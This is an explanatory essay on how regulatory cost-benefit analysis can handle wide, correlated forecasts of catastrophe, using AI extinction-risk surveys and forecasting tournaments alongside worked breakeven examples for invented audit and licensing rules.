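# Acting on wide, correlated forecasts of catastrophe in regulatory cost-benefit analysis

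## What must a regulator show, and why do catastrophes make it hard?

Regulatory cost-benefit analysis estimates, in money, the benefits and costs of a proposed government rule before it is adopted. In the United States, presidents of both parties have required it of federal agencies since Ronald Reagan's executive order of 1981. Some form of it is now common in all OECD countries, as Krutilla and Graham report in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Air Pollution, Energy, and Climate Regulations* (2023). Agencies have used it most for harms such as car crashes and dirty air, which occur every year and leave records analysts can count. The method is harder to apply to catastrophes such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic from an engineered virus, which leave few records or none.

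### How an agency analyses a rule

The analyst begins with a baseline, a description of what will happen if the agency does nothing. In assessing a rule on truck brakes, the analyst does not count crashes that better brakes, already on sale, would have prevented anyway. The analyst then identifies alternatives, which usually include stricter and looser versions of the rule, estimates the costs and benefits of each, and puts both into money where possible. Businesses normally pay the costs first and may then pass them on in higher prices or lower pay. The net benefit of a rule is its benefits minus its costs, compared with having no rule.

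Many of the largest benefits are deaths avoided, which agencies price with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Despite the name, agencies are pricing small reductions in risk, as Sunstein explains in *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014). If people will pay an average of $70 each to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, 100,000 of them will together pay $7 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $7 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, entirely because of changes in prices and real incomes.

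Costs often come years before benefits, so the analyst also discounts future sums, counting them for less than the same sums today. At a yearly rate of 2 percent, $100 million in fifty years is worth about $37 million now. At 7 percent it is worth about $3.4 million. In November 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on these analyses, and set the default rate at 2.0 percent, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The choice of rate matters little for benefits that come soon. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed its 2011 rule on mercury and other toxic air pollutants, it put the yearly benefits at $37 to $90 billion with a 3 percent rate and at $33 to $81 billion with a 7 percent rate. For a disaster that may lie decades away, the rate can determine whether the benefits of a rule exceed its costs.

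Here is an ordinary calculation with invented numbers. Two million workers use a machine, each with a 1-in-100,000 risk per year of dying in an accident with it, so the baseline is 20 deaths a year. A rule requiring guards on the machines would prevent a quarter of those deaths. At $14.2 million per death, preventing 5 deaths a year is worth $71 million, and fewer injuries add $9 million. The guards cost $50 million a year, so the rule has a net benefit of $30 million a year.

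A rule should have a positive net benefit, and the agency should also pick the alternative with the highest net benefit. In Sunstein's example, Approach A costs $200 million a year and saves 51 lives, while Approach B costs $300 million and saves 60.

| VSL | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $4 million | −$60 million |
| $7 million | $157 million | $120 million |
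| $14.2 million | $524 million | $552 million |

Sunstein writes that B is the better choice at a VSL of $7 million, but this is an arithmetic slip. B saves nine more lives for an extra $100 million, or about $11 million each, so it is the better choice only when the VSL is higher than that, as the Department of Transportation's current figure is.

The agency sends the finished analysis and the draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. It may not publish a significant rule until OIRA has finished its review, and it must prepare a full analysis for rules with an impact of roughly $100 million a year or more. It has to show that the benefits "justify" the costs, to the extent that the law lets it consider costs. Krutilla and Graham trace that word to Bill Clinton, who used it to replace Reagan's strictly numerical test. The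 change lets agencies consider effects that nobody has managed to put in dollars. Monetised estimates are still very important in practice. Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, found that monetised benefits exceeded monetised costs for nearly every recent major rule where the agency had estimated both.

OIRA's reach has grown since then. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026), agencies that used to make rules independently of the White House must now coordinate them with OIRA, following a Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to remove agency heads. President Trump has also told agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one.

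Only agencies that want to act face this scrutiny. OIRA reviews what agencies send it, and no agency has to show that leaving a danger alone is the better choice. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, considers this a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the method. He argues that inaction is far more likely than rash action to make catastrophes worse, and that some precautions against pandemics, asteroids and advanced AI would pass the current cost-benefit test. He may be right about the institutions, but an agency that took up one of these dangers would still need numbers for its analysis, and these would be very hard to get.

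### The benefit of preventing a catastrophe

For a rule against a catastrophe, the expected benefit has three factors:

benefit = *p* × *r* × *L*

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the rule over some stated period, *r* is the share of that probability the rule removes, and *L* is the loss in money if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 per year, the rule removes a tenth of it, and the loss would be $1 trillion. The benefit is then $100 million a year, and the rule is worth having if it costs less than that. For rules that would make a disaster milder instead of less likely, *r* can stand for the share of the expected loss removed. The machine guard fits the same formula, with 20 deaths a year as the expected loss and a quarter as the share removed, but regulators can estimate that loss by counting deaths on machines, which they can't do for a catastrophe.

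The first difficulty is estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, because a record with no occurrences is compatible with many probabilities. An event with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 45 percent chance of not occurring in eighty years. Eighty years without the event are therefore weak evidence that the yearly chance is below 1 percent, and almost no help in choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. This reasoning also assumes that the yearly chance is constant, which is a poor assumption for dangers from new technology. So the agency has to fall back on models or expert judgement.

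The share of the risk that a rule would remove may be even harder to estimate than the probability of the catastrophe. An agency can compare factories that have guards with factories that do not, but it has no such comparison for a rule on virus research. It has to reason about which routes lead to the disaster, how many of them the rule would close, and whether people would comply. The rule could even increase the risk if it drives the dangerous work to places that take less care. Sunstein rightly mentions this difficulty separately from that of the probability, since an agency could know exactly how likely a financial meltdown was and still not know how one more reporting requirement would change that likelihood.

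The loss is hard to value because the usual prices come from small risks. What people pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death is an unreliable guide to the value of preventing an event that would kill a tenth of the population and wreck the economy in which they earn the money. Livermore adds that if everyone died, the sum of their statistical lives would leave out all the people who would otherwise have lived later. Losses may also be "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme outcomes are unusually common, so the average loss can depend mostly on cases that no one has studied closely. In 2010, for example, a group of government agencies agreed on a figure for the damage from one ton of carbon dioxide emissions, the social cost of carbon. The central value was $21.40, but the range spanned almost a factor of fourteen, from $4.70 to $64.90.

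If an agency's high estimate for each of the three factors is ten times its low estimate, the highest possible benefit is a thousand times the lowest, because the ranges multiply. By comparison, the top of the EPA's range for its mercury rule was about two and a half times the bottom, and Sunstein describes ranges for this kind of pollution as very large.

### Different ways of not knowing

Economists have distinguished risk from uncertainty since Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the analyst can list the outcomes and give each a probability, as with dice or car crashes. Under deep, or Knightian, uncertainty, the analyst can list the outcomes but cannot give their probabilities with confidence. Sunstein also mentions ignorance, where the analyst cannot even list the outcomes.

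Disagreement among experts is different from deep uncertainty. One expert may be quite sure that the yearly chance of some disaster is 1 in 100, and another equally sure that it is 1 in 10,000. Each sees an ordinary risk, but the agency has a problem, and how serious it is depends on whether the agency has any grounds for preferring one expert to the other. Experts may also agree that nobody knows the chance, in which case there is deep uncertainty without disagreement. The wide benefit ranges for fine-particle pollution come from competing scientific studies, so they reflect disagreement, which more research could in principle settle.

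An agency that cannot give one number may give a range, meaning a lower and an upper limit with no claim about which value in between is likelier. A probability distribution also assigns a probability to every part of the range. People turn a range into a distribution without noticing, usually by taking the midpoint. In Sunstein's example, a rule costs $200 million and has benefits somewhere between $50 million and $205 million. The agency cannot tell from that range alone whether the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If every value is equally likely, the expected benefit is $127.5 million and the rule fails badly. Sunstein allows that the rule could pass if the top value were by far the most probable. If the benefit is either $50 million or $205 million, the agency needs to be about 97 percent sure of the higher figure for the expected benefit to reach $200 million.

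A wide forecast is also different from a biased one. A forecaster is biased if the errors, meaning the differences between the forecasts and the true values, tend to fall on one side. Someone who puts a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 has made a wide forecast that may well contain the truth. If the truth is nearer 1 in 5,000, someone who says "1 in 200" every time is making narrow, biased forecasts. Width is visible in the forecast itself, but bias can be detected only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Sunstein reports that for ordinary rules, agencies' estimates often turn out wrong but are too high about as often as too low, a check that nobody can make for a catastrophe that has not happened.

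Errors can also be shared. Suppose a workshop calibrates five thermometers against a standard that is 2 degrees too warm, and each thermometer also has its own small fault, typically half a degree up or down. Averaging the five readings reduces the effect of the individual faults to about a fifth of a degree, and averaging five hundred would almost eliminate it. But the 2-degree error remains however many thermometers the workshop adds. Because the readings lie close together, someone who knows nothing about the standard will take their agreement as a sign of accuracy. That person also can't correct the error, because they don't know whether the standard is too warm or too cold.

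Forecasters who work from the same data, use the same models or read each other's estimates are in much the same position as the thermometers, and so are rules that rely on the same guidance. OIRA and the agencies treat documents such as Circular A-4 and the social cost of carbon as binding until someone formally changes them. This keeps analyses consistent, but it also carries any mistake in those documents into every analysis that uses them. Agencies used the 2010 carbon figure in rules for cars, lorries, refrigerators and small motors. If the figure was too low, they underestimated the climate benefits of all those rules. In 2013 a new working group raised the central value to about $36, partly because newer models gave more weight to sea-level rise.

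### Two easy mistakes

An analyst who cannot put a number on a catastrophe is tempted to leave it out of the total and only describe it in the text. The total then includes the rule's costs but not its main benefit, which in effect values that benefit at zero, an estimate that usually nobody involved believes. The same thing happens when agencies repeal rules. Krutilla and Graham note that the first Trump administration lost much of its deregulatory agenda in court, partly because its analyses did not adequately consider the benefits the country would give up.

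The opposite mistake is to let any imaginable catastrophe justify any cost. An advocate might multiply a loss of $500 trillion by a one-in-a-million chance that the rule prevents it, get a benefit of $500 million, and conclude that the rule is well worth its cost. But if that probability was a guess, one in a billion may be just as good a guess, and the benefit would then be $500,000. An agency can use breakeven analysis to calculate how high the probability must be for the rule to pay for itself, but it still needs some reason to think the real probability is that high. Agencies sometimes appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which says, roughly, that government should guard even against speculative dangers. Sunstein points out that the principle appears nowhere in the governing executive orders, and he has long objected that it paralyses regulators because they can imagine disasters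 whether they act or not. For example, a ban on some line of virus research might prevent a leak that kills millions, but it might also delay a vaccine that would save as many.

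## How wide are forecasts of catastrophe, and are they reliable enough to use?

When an agency has no past cases to count, it has to ask people how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers have done this several times since 2022, most often about AI, and the answers run from less than 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The answers differ partly because people disagree and partly because the researchers asked about different events.

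### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, even though they think governments should not use such forecasts.

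The 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters:

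| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Participants worked through four stages, discussing the questions in teams, revising their own forecasts and explaining their reasoning in writing. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Rewarding accuracy was harder, since nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100. For questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. This works if more effort brings people closer to the truth, and if forecasters have no better way to guess other people's answers than to work out the right one.

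The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts were less worried than the rest. AI experts in the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 percent, against 3 percent for AI experts overall, but this is weak evidence because there were only five of them. The superforecasters' higher scores are also weak evidence, because they came from predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. Superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

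Participants who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some causes, such as weak governments, could make all three more likely. But the dangers are very different, so part of each answer probably reflects how dangerous the person thinks the world is in general. If so, an expert's high figures for two dangers may both contain the same error, so an agency should not treat one as support for the other.

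Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other. The format may be part of the reason, as one participant recalled in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. The institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI work on the disagreement directly. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent, a ratio of almost 170. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the researchers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. More discussion is unlikely to remove such differences.

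### Newer surveys

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures for AI are now mainly useful as a baseline. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

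The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. The expected benefit of a rule is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe, so an agency that thought every respondent equally credible should use the mean, which makes the benefit more than three times as large as the median does. High answers were also fairly common. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

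Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how this survey's question frames the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention the criticism that researchers who chose to reply may differ from those who did not. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and after each round the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons. The survey covered 24 risks from AI, and each expert rated only the ones they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

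On average, the experts saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from each of 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no further measures specific to AI. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as hacking or designing weapons that could let AI systems cause mass harm. The narrow 95 percent interval around that figure, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, but individual experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may also be more worried than the field as a whole, because some of the experts volunteered. Of the 826 people invited through channels the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey.

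An agency could not put the 21.5 percent directly into its analysis, because the experts gave one probability for harms of very different sizes. The study's definition of catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and harms with no price, such as a global collapse of democracy. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death avoided, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold. The agency would therefore not know which loss to multiply the probability by.

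The study also offers some evidence on how much of the risk policy could remove, which few surveys cover. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by organisations and governments, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell by a little under half, to 12 percent. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts short and concede that experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. So the reduction can't be credited to any particular rule, though it suggests that these experts think policy could make a large difference.

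Individuals' estimates vary even more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is at least nine times what the median AI expert in the tournament had given for the whole period to 2050. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists other well-known estimates, the highest being computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent, and notes that many of them have no date and that people mean different things by "doom".

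### Where the width comes from

One source of width is each person's own uncertainty, which a single probability can hide. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent may report the average, about 5 percent. Someone else may report 5 percent because several lines of evidence point there. The first person's estimate could change a great deal after one good study. Published intervals often don't measure this uncertainty. In the tournament, the top of the 95 percent interval for the superforecasters' median on extinction from all causes was only about twice the bottom, but that interval reflects how precisely the organisers measured the median, not how sure the individual forecasters were.

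Forecasters also disagree with each other. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, an almost fiftyfold range. For superforecasters, the middle half ran from a value too close to zero to read on a graph up to only 1 percent. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimated that individual uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters each account for roughly half of the variation in forecasts about AI. That estimate covers all their questions, including many about ordinary AI progress, so the shares for catastrophe could be quite different.

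The rest of the width comes from differences between the questions. The tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at around 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues set it at a million. This helps explain why the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030 and the newer panel gave figures above 20 percent for almost the same date. The newer experts may well also be more worried, but nobody can tell by how much from these two numbers.

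An analyst can err just as badly by spreading a forecast for the century evenly over the years. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, which would mean about 0.04 percent by 2030 if the risk were spread evenly. Their median for 2030 was 0.0001 percent, roughly 400 times lower, because they expected nearly all the danger to come later. An agency that assumed an even spread and discounted future losses would therefore overstate the benefit of the rule.

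Forecasts also depend on when people expect powerful AI to arrive. In a follow-up questionnaire, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but at 1 percent if they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Someone who gives a low number may therefore think powerful AI is safe, or only that it is far away. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer between 40 and 60 percent from an audience at Harvard, compared with 5 percent in the 2023 survey from which the question was adapted. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, more than two years had passed, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

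A cost-benefit analysis needs the probability of catastrophe without the rule, but survey designers rarely specify what forecasters should assume about other policies. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that nobody can define this baseline for AI. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask, so developing AI is hard to separate from making it safer. This is a serious problem for a forecast about AI in general. An agency considering one particular requirement has an easier task, since it can ask what developers already do and what they would do next year without the rule.

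In a survey of the public, the institute's researchers found that people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand, so somebody should test it on experts before an agency relies on their percentages.

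An agency can remove much of this last kind of width with little effort by asking about the event, period and baseline that its rule concerns, and by putting the question in more than one form. Climate economists have a similar problem with estimates of losses. In its 2022 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, declined to give a robust range for global economic damages from warming because the estimates varied widely and came from methods too different to compare. A range from the lowest to the highest published figure would not have had a clear meaning.

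### The case against using the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. But a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's number is not a reason unless something supports it. They look for three kinds of support for forecasts of extinction from AI and find none.

The most familiar kind of evidence is past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of a car accident from earlier accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20 percent. AI has no comparable set of past cases, or "reference class". Forecasters have tried using the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, but they can't infer from either whether people will lose control of a machine more capable than themselves.

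A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Attempts to predict AI in this way often start from guesses about how much computation the human brain performs, which don't help predict whether people would keep control of AI.

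The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue mathematically that a record cannot reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same except when it is below 1 percent, in which case G states 1 percent. A common way to score them uses the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened.

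G's lower limit, *ε*, is 0.01 here and matters only for events with true probabilities below it, which are a fraction *ε* of all events. F's average advantage on those events is also about *ε*, so its average advantage across all events is about *ε*², or 0.0001. Individual scores vary far more than that by luck, with a variance of around 0.1, and averaging over *N* forecasts reduces this noise only in proportion to the square root of *N*. Detecting F's advantage therefore takes around 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

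These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events in the example. If they answered the same questions, luck would mostly affect both alike, and around 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with true probabilities below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. So researchers could in principle identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare dangers. But the test would have to use events that happen often enough somewhere to score, such as bank failures or extreme storms. This would bring back the difficulty about reference classes, because skill at forecasting storms may not carry over to AI. Existing track records on short-range questions have the same limit.

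Narayanan and Kapoor also think the forecasts are probably too high. People who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI will change the world, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the overlap between forecasters and the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to such risks. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts said they had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This kind of selection could plausibly explain some of the experts' higher estimates, but it is a weaker objection to the superforecasters' lower ones. Half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusual in other ways.

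They acknowledge reasons why forecasts might also be too low, but find these less persuasive and set them aside. They think the people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. But deciding who has to justify their position doesn't help an agency decide whether the true figure is above or below the forecasts.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A forecast of extinction within a decade will eventually prove right or wrong, but too late for a regulator to use the result. Forecasters could partly answer her by naming earlier events that would change their estimates. In the project with 22 participants, an agency would most want to know which findings would bring the 20 percent and 0.12 percent estimates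 closer together.

### Can an agency do without a number?

An agency that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to adopt the rule. The rule in the earlier example costs $100 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. If the agency rejects it because nobody knows the probability, it acts as if the yearly chance of the loss were below 1 in 1,000. It may have other grounds, such as a lack of legal authority, but if it decides on costs and benefits alone, it has judged the probability without writing that judgement down or letting others criticise it.

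The IPCC could decline to give a range because it reviews research and does not issue rules. American agencies needed some value for a ton of carbon dioxide to write their rules, and when they published the 2010 figure with its range, critics had something specific to attack.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that every decision implies a probability and still say that an agency should not defend a costly restriction with a guess. Their argument is weaker when they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader objected in a comment on their essay, anyone who thinks these risks can't be estimated can't be confident that restrictions would increase them either.

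A second reply is that an agency may not need an accurate probability, only some assurance that it is above or below the point where the rule's benefits equal its costs. If a rule against an AI catastrophe breaks even at a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe by 2100, its benefits exceed its costs at both tournament medians, 2.13 and 12 percent, and the agency does not have to decide between the two groups. If the rule breaks even at 5 percent, it is justified at the higher median but not at the lower one, so the agency does have to decide. Whether the width of a forecast matters therefore depends on the rule, and an agency can't tell until it knows what the rule costs and how much of the risk it removes.

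The tournament offers some evidence that people can disagree greatly about a probability and still agree on what to do. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters. Both gave the largest share to reducing risks from AI, although their median probabilities of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. The groups disagreed, however, when the organisers asked after the tournament how to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers. The superforecasters put nuclear war first.

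Saeri and colleagues use a different kind of threshold. They say that many risk management systems, including American guidelines for dam safety, would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. If the limit is strict enough, action could be warranted even when the estimate is several times too high. But dam engineers have records of past dam failures. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to their definitions could move a particular risk across the 10 percent threshold.

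The threshold reply is also much weaker if experts and superforecasters both exaggerate rare dangers, perhaps because they answered in percentages, since both medians could then be above the threshold when the true probability is below it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit many possible levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. An agency can defend such a policy without any forecast of catastrophe. But if it considered only these policies, it would reject every rule whose benefits come mainly from preventing catastrophe, including cheap rules whose benefits would exceed their costs even at a probability far below either group's forecast.

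## When do bounds on costs and benefits settle the decision?

An agency that has only ranges for a rule's costs and benefits can sometimes decide by subtraction. At worst, the rule delivers its lowest benefit at its highest cost. At best, it delivers its highest benefit at its lowest cost. The net-benefit range therefore runs

from (lowest benefit − highest cost) to (highest benefit − lowest cost).

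If both ends of the range of net benefits are positive, the rule is better than no rule wherever in their ranges the true costs and benefits lie, and the agency should act. This case is called dominance. If both ends are negative, the agency should not act. If the range includes zero, the bounds alone don't settle the decision, and the agency needs better information or another principle, such as guarding against the worst outcome.

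The test is strict. In the first section's example, a rule costs $200 million and has benefits between $50 million and $205 million, so its net benefit lies between −$150 million and $5 million. The rule is undecided under the test, even though nearly all of that range is negative.

Whether bounds settle a decision can depend on where an agency sets them. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in all vehicles sold after 2018. Sunstein (2014) reports in *The Limits of Quantification* that the department estimated costs of $546 to $620 million, or perhaps as much as $924 million, and benefits of $265 to $396 million, with a high estimate of $595 million. On the main estimates, the net benefit is between −$355 million and −$150 million, so the rule fails. Including the extreme estimates widens the range to between −$659 million and $49 million, which leaves the decision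 unsettled.

The department adopted the rule anyway and cited effects to which it had not assigned a dollar value. It noted that many of the victims are small children, sometimes hit by a parent, and that cameras also make parking easier.

### Breakeven analysis

When an agency has no estimate of an important quantity, it can calculate how large that quantity would have to be for benefits to equal costs. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 called for this calculation where unquantified effects were likely to matter, but did not explain how agencies should use the result.

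When an agency can't say what a rule's benefits are worth, Sunstein proposes that it compare the rule's cost with a lower or upper bound on those benefits. Suppose a rule costs $200 million. If the agency can show that the benefits are worth at least $200 million, the rule passes without a better estimate. If it can show that they are worth at most $150 million, the rule fails. Sunstein thinks agencies often have such bounds in mind when they say that a rule breaks even, and he wants them to state the bounds openly.

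Sunstein tries this on the camera rule, where he takes the shortfall to be about $200 million. If easier parking is worth at least $30 per car, it would add $180 million across 6 million cars. (His 2014 draft has 60,000 cars, which would add only $1.8 million.) Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure at the time, and using that value would add another $45 million. Together these additions would cover the shortfall, but the $30 is an assumption. Sunstein notes that a camera costs about $45 on many cars and that many buyers don't seem willing to pay it. Those buyers could just as easily value easier parking at $5 as at $30, so their reluctance doesn't establish a lower bound.

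The Department of Justice had the same problem with its 2012 standards against rape in prisons, which cost $468.5 million a year. It valued preventing the most serious abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 per adult victim, and the total yearly harm at about $52 billion. On these figures the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1 percent of the total. The low breakeven figure is no evidence that the standards would prevent that many cases, and, as Sunstein points out, the department never explained why they would.

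Analyses of rules against terrorism have the same gap. The Department of Homeland Security proposed controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into a bomb, at a cost of $95.5 million a year. It put the damage from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing at $1.35 billion, so the controls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. A Coast Guard rule on identity-card readers needed to prevent one average attack every 130.9 years to break even. Neither figure shows whether the rule would prevent attacks that often. Sunstein calls results like these conditional justifications, meaning that the rule is worth having if a stated assumption holds. They are useful mainly because other people can test the assumption.

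Sometimes even the breakeven figure is extremely uncertain. In Sunstein's example of a rule against financial crises, the rule costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and a crisis costs between $150 billion and $51 trillion. To break even, the rule would have to lower the probability of a crisis by 3.3 percentage points in the least favourable case and by 0.0006 percentage points in the most favourable. Sunstein reports that some critics regard breakeven analysis as a pretence of knowledge, and he accepts that it may sometimes be of no use, in which case the agency may simply have to pick an option.

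### Two invented rules

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1 to 10 percent chance of happening in the next ten years and would cause a loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. At $14.2 million per death, $1 trillion corresponds to about 70,000 deaths with no other damage. An agency is considering two rules for the firms that do the dangerous work.

An audit rule would make the firms pay for outside inspections. It would cost $10 to $40 million over the ten years and remove 5 to 10 percent of the probability. A licensing rule would forbid the work without a permit. It would cost $20 to $60 billion and remove 10 to 50 percent of the probability. All sums are already discounted, and neither rule has any other benefit.

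The benefit is again *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that probability the rule removes, and *L* is the loss. The audit rule's lowest benefit is 0.1 percent of 5 percent of $1 trillion, or $50 million. Its highest is 10 percent of 10 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.

| | Audit rule | Licensing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.01 to $0.04 billion | $20 to $60 billion |
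| Share of probability removed | 5% to 10% | 10% to 50% |
| Benefit | $0.05 to $100 billion | $0.1 to $500 billion |
| Net benefit | $0.01 to $99.99 billion | −$59.9 to $480 billion |
| Breakeven probability | 0.001% to 0.08% | 0.4% to 60% |
| Result | Act | Undecided |

The audit rule's highest benefit is 2,000 times its lowest, but even the lowest exceeds the highest cost, so the agency can adopt the rule without narrowing the range. The licensing rule could do far more good, but it could also waste almost $60 billion.

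To find the breakeven probability, set the benefit equal to the cost *C* and solve for *p*:

breakeven probability = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The highest breakeven probability comes from the highest cost, the smallest share of the probability removed and the smallest loss. For the audit rule, it is $0.04 billion divided by 5 percent of $1 trillion, or 0.08 percent. The lowest probability the agency considers credible is 0.1 percent, so the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost at every credible probability. For the licensing rule, the breakeven probability is 0.4 percent if the rule costs $20 billion and removes half the probability of a $10 trillion loss, but 60 percent if it costs $60 billion and removes a tenth of the probability of a $1 trillion loss.

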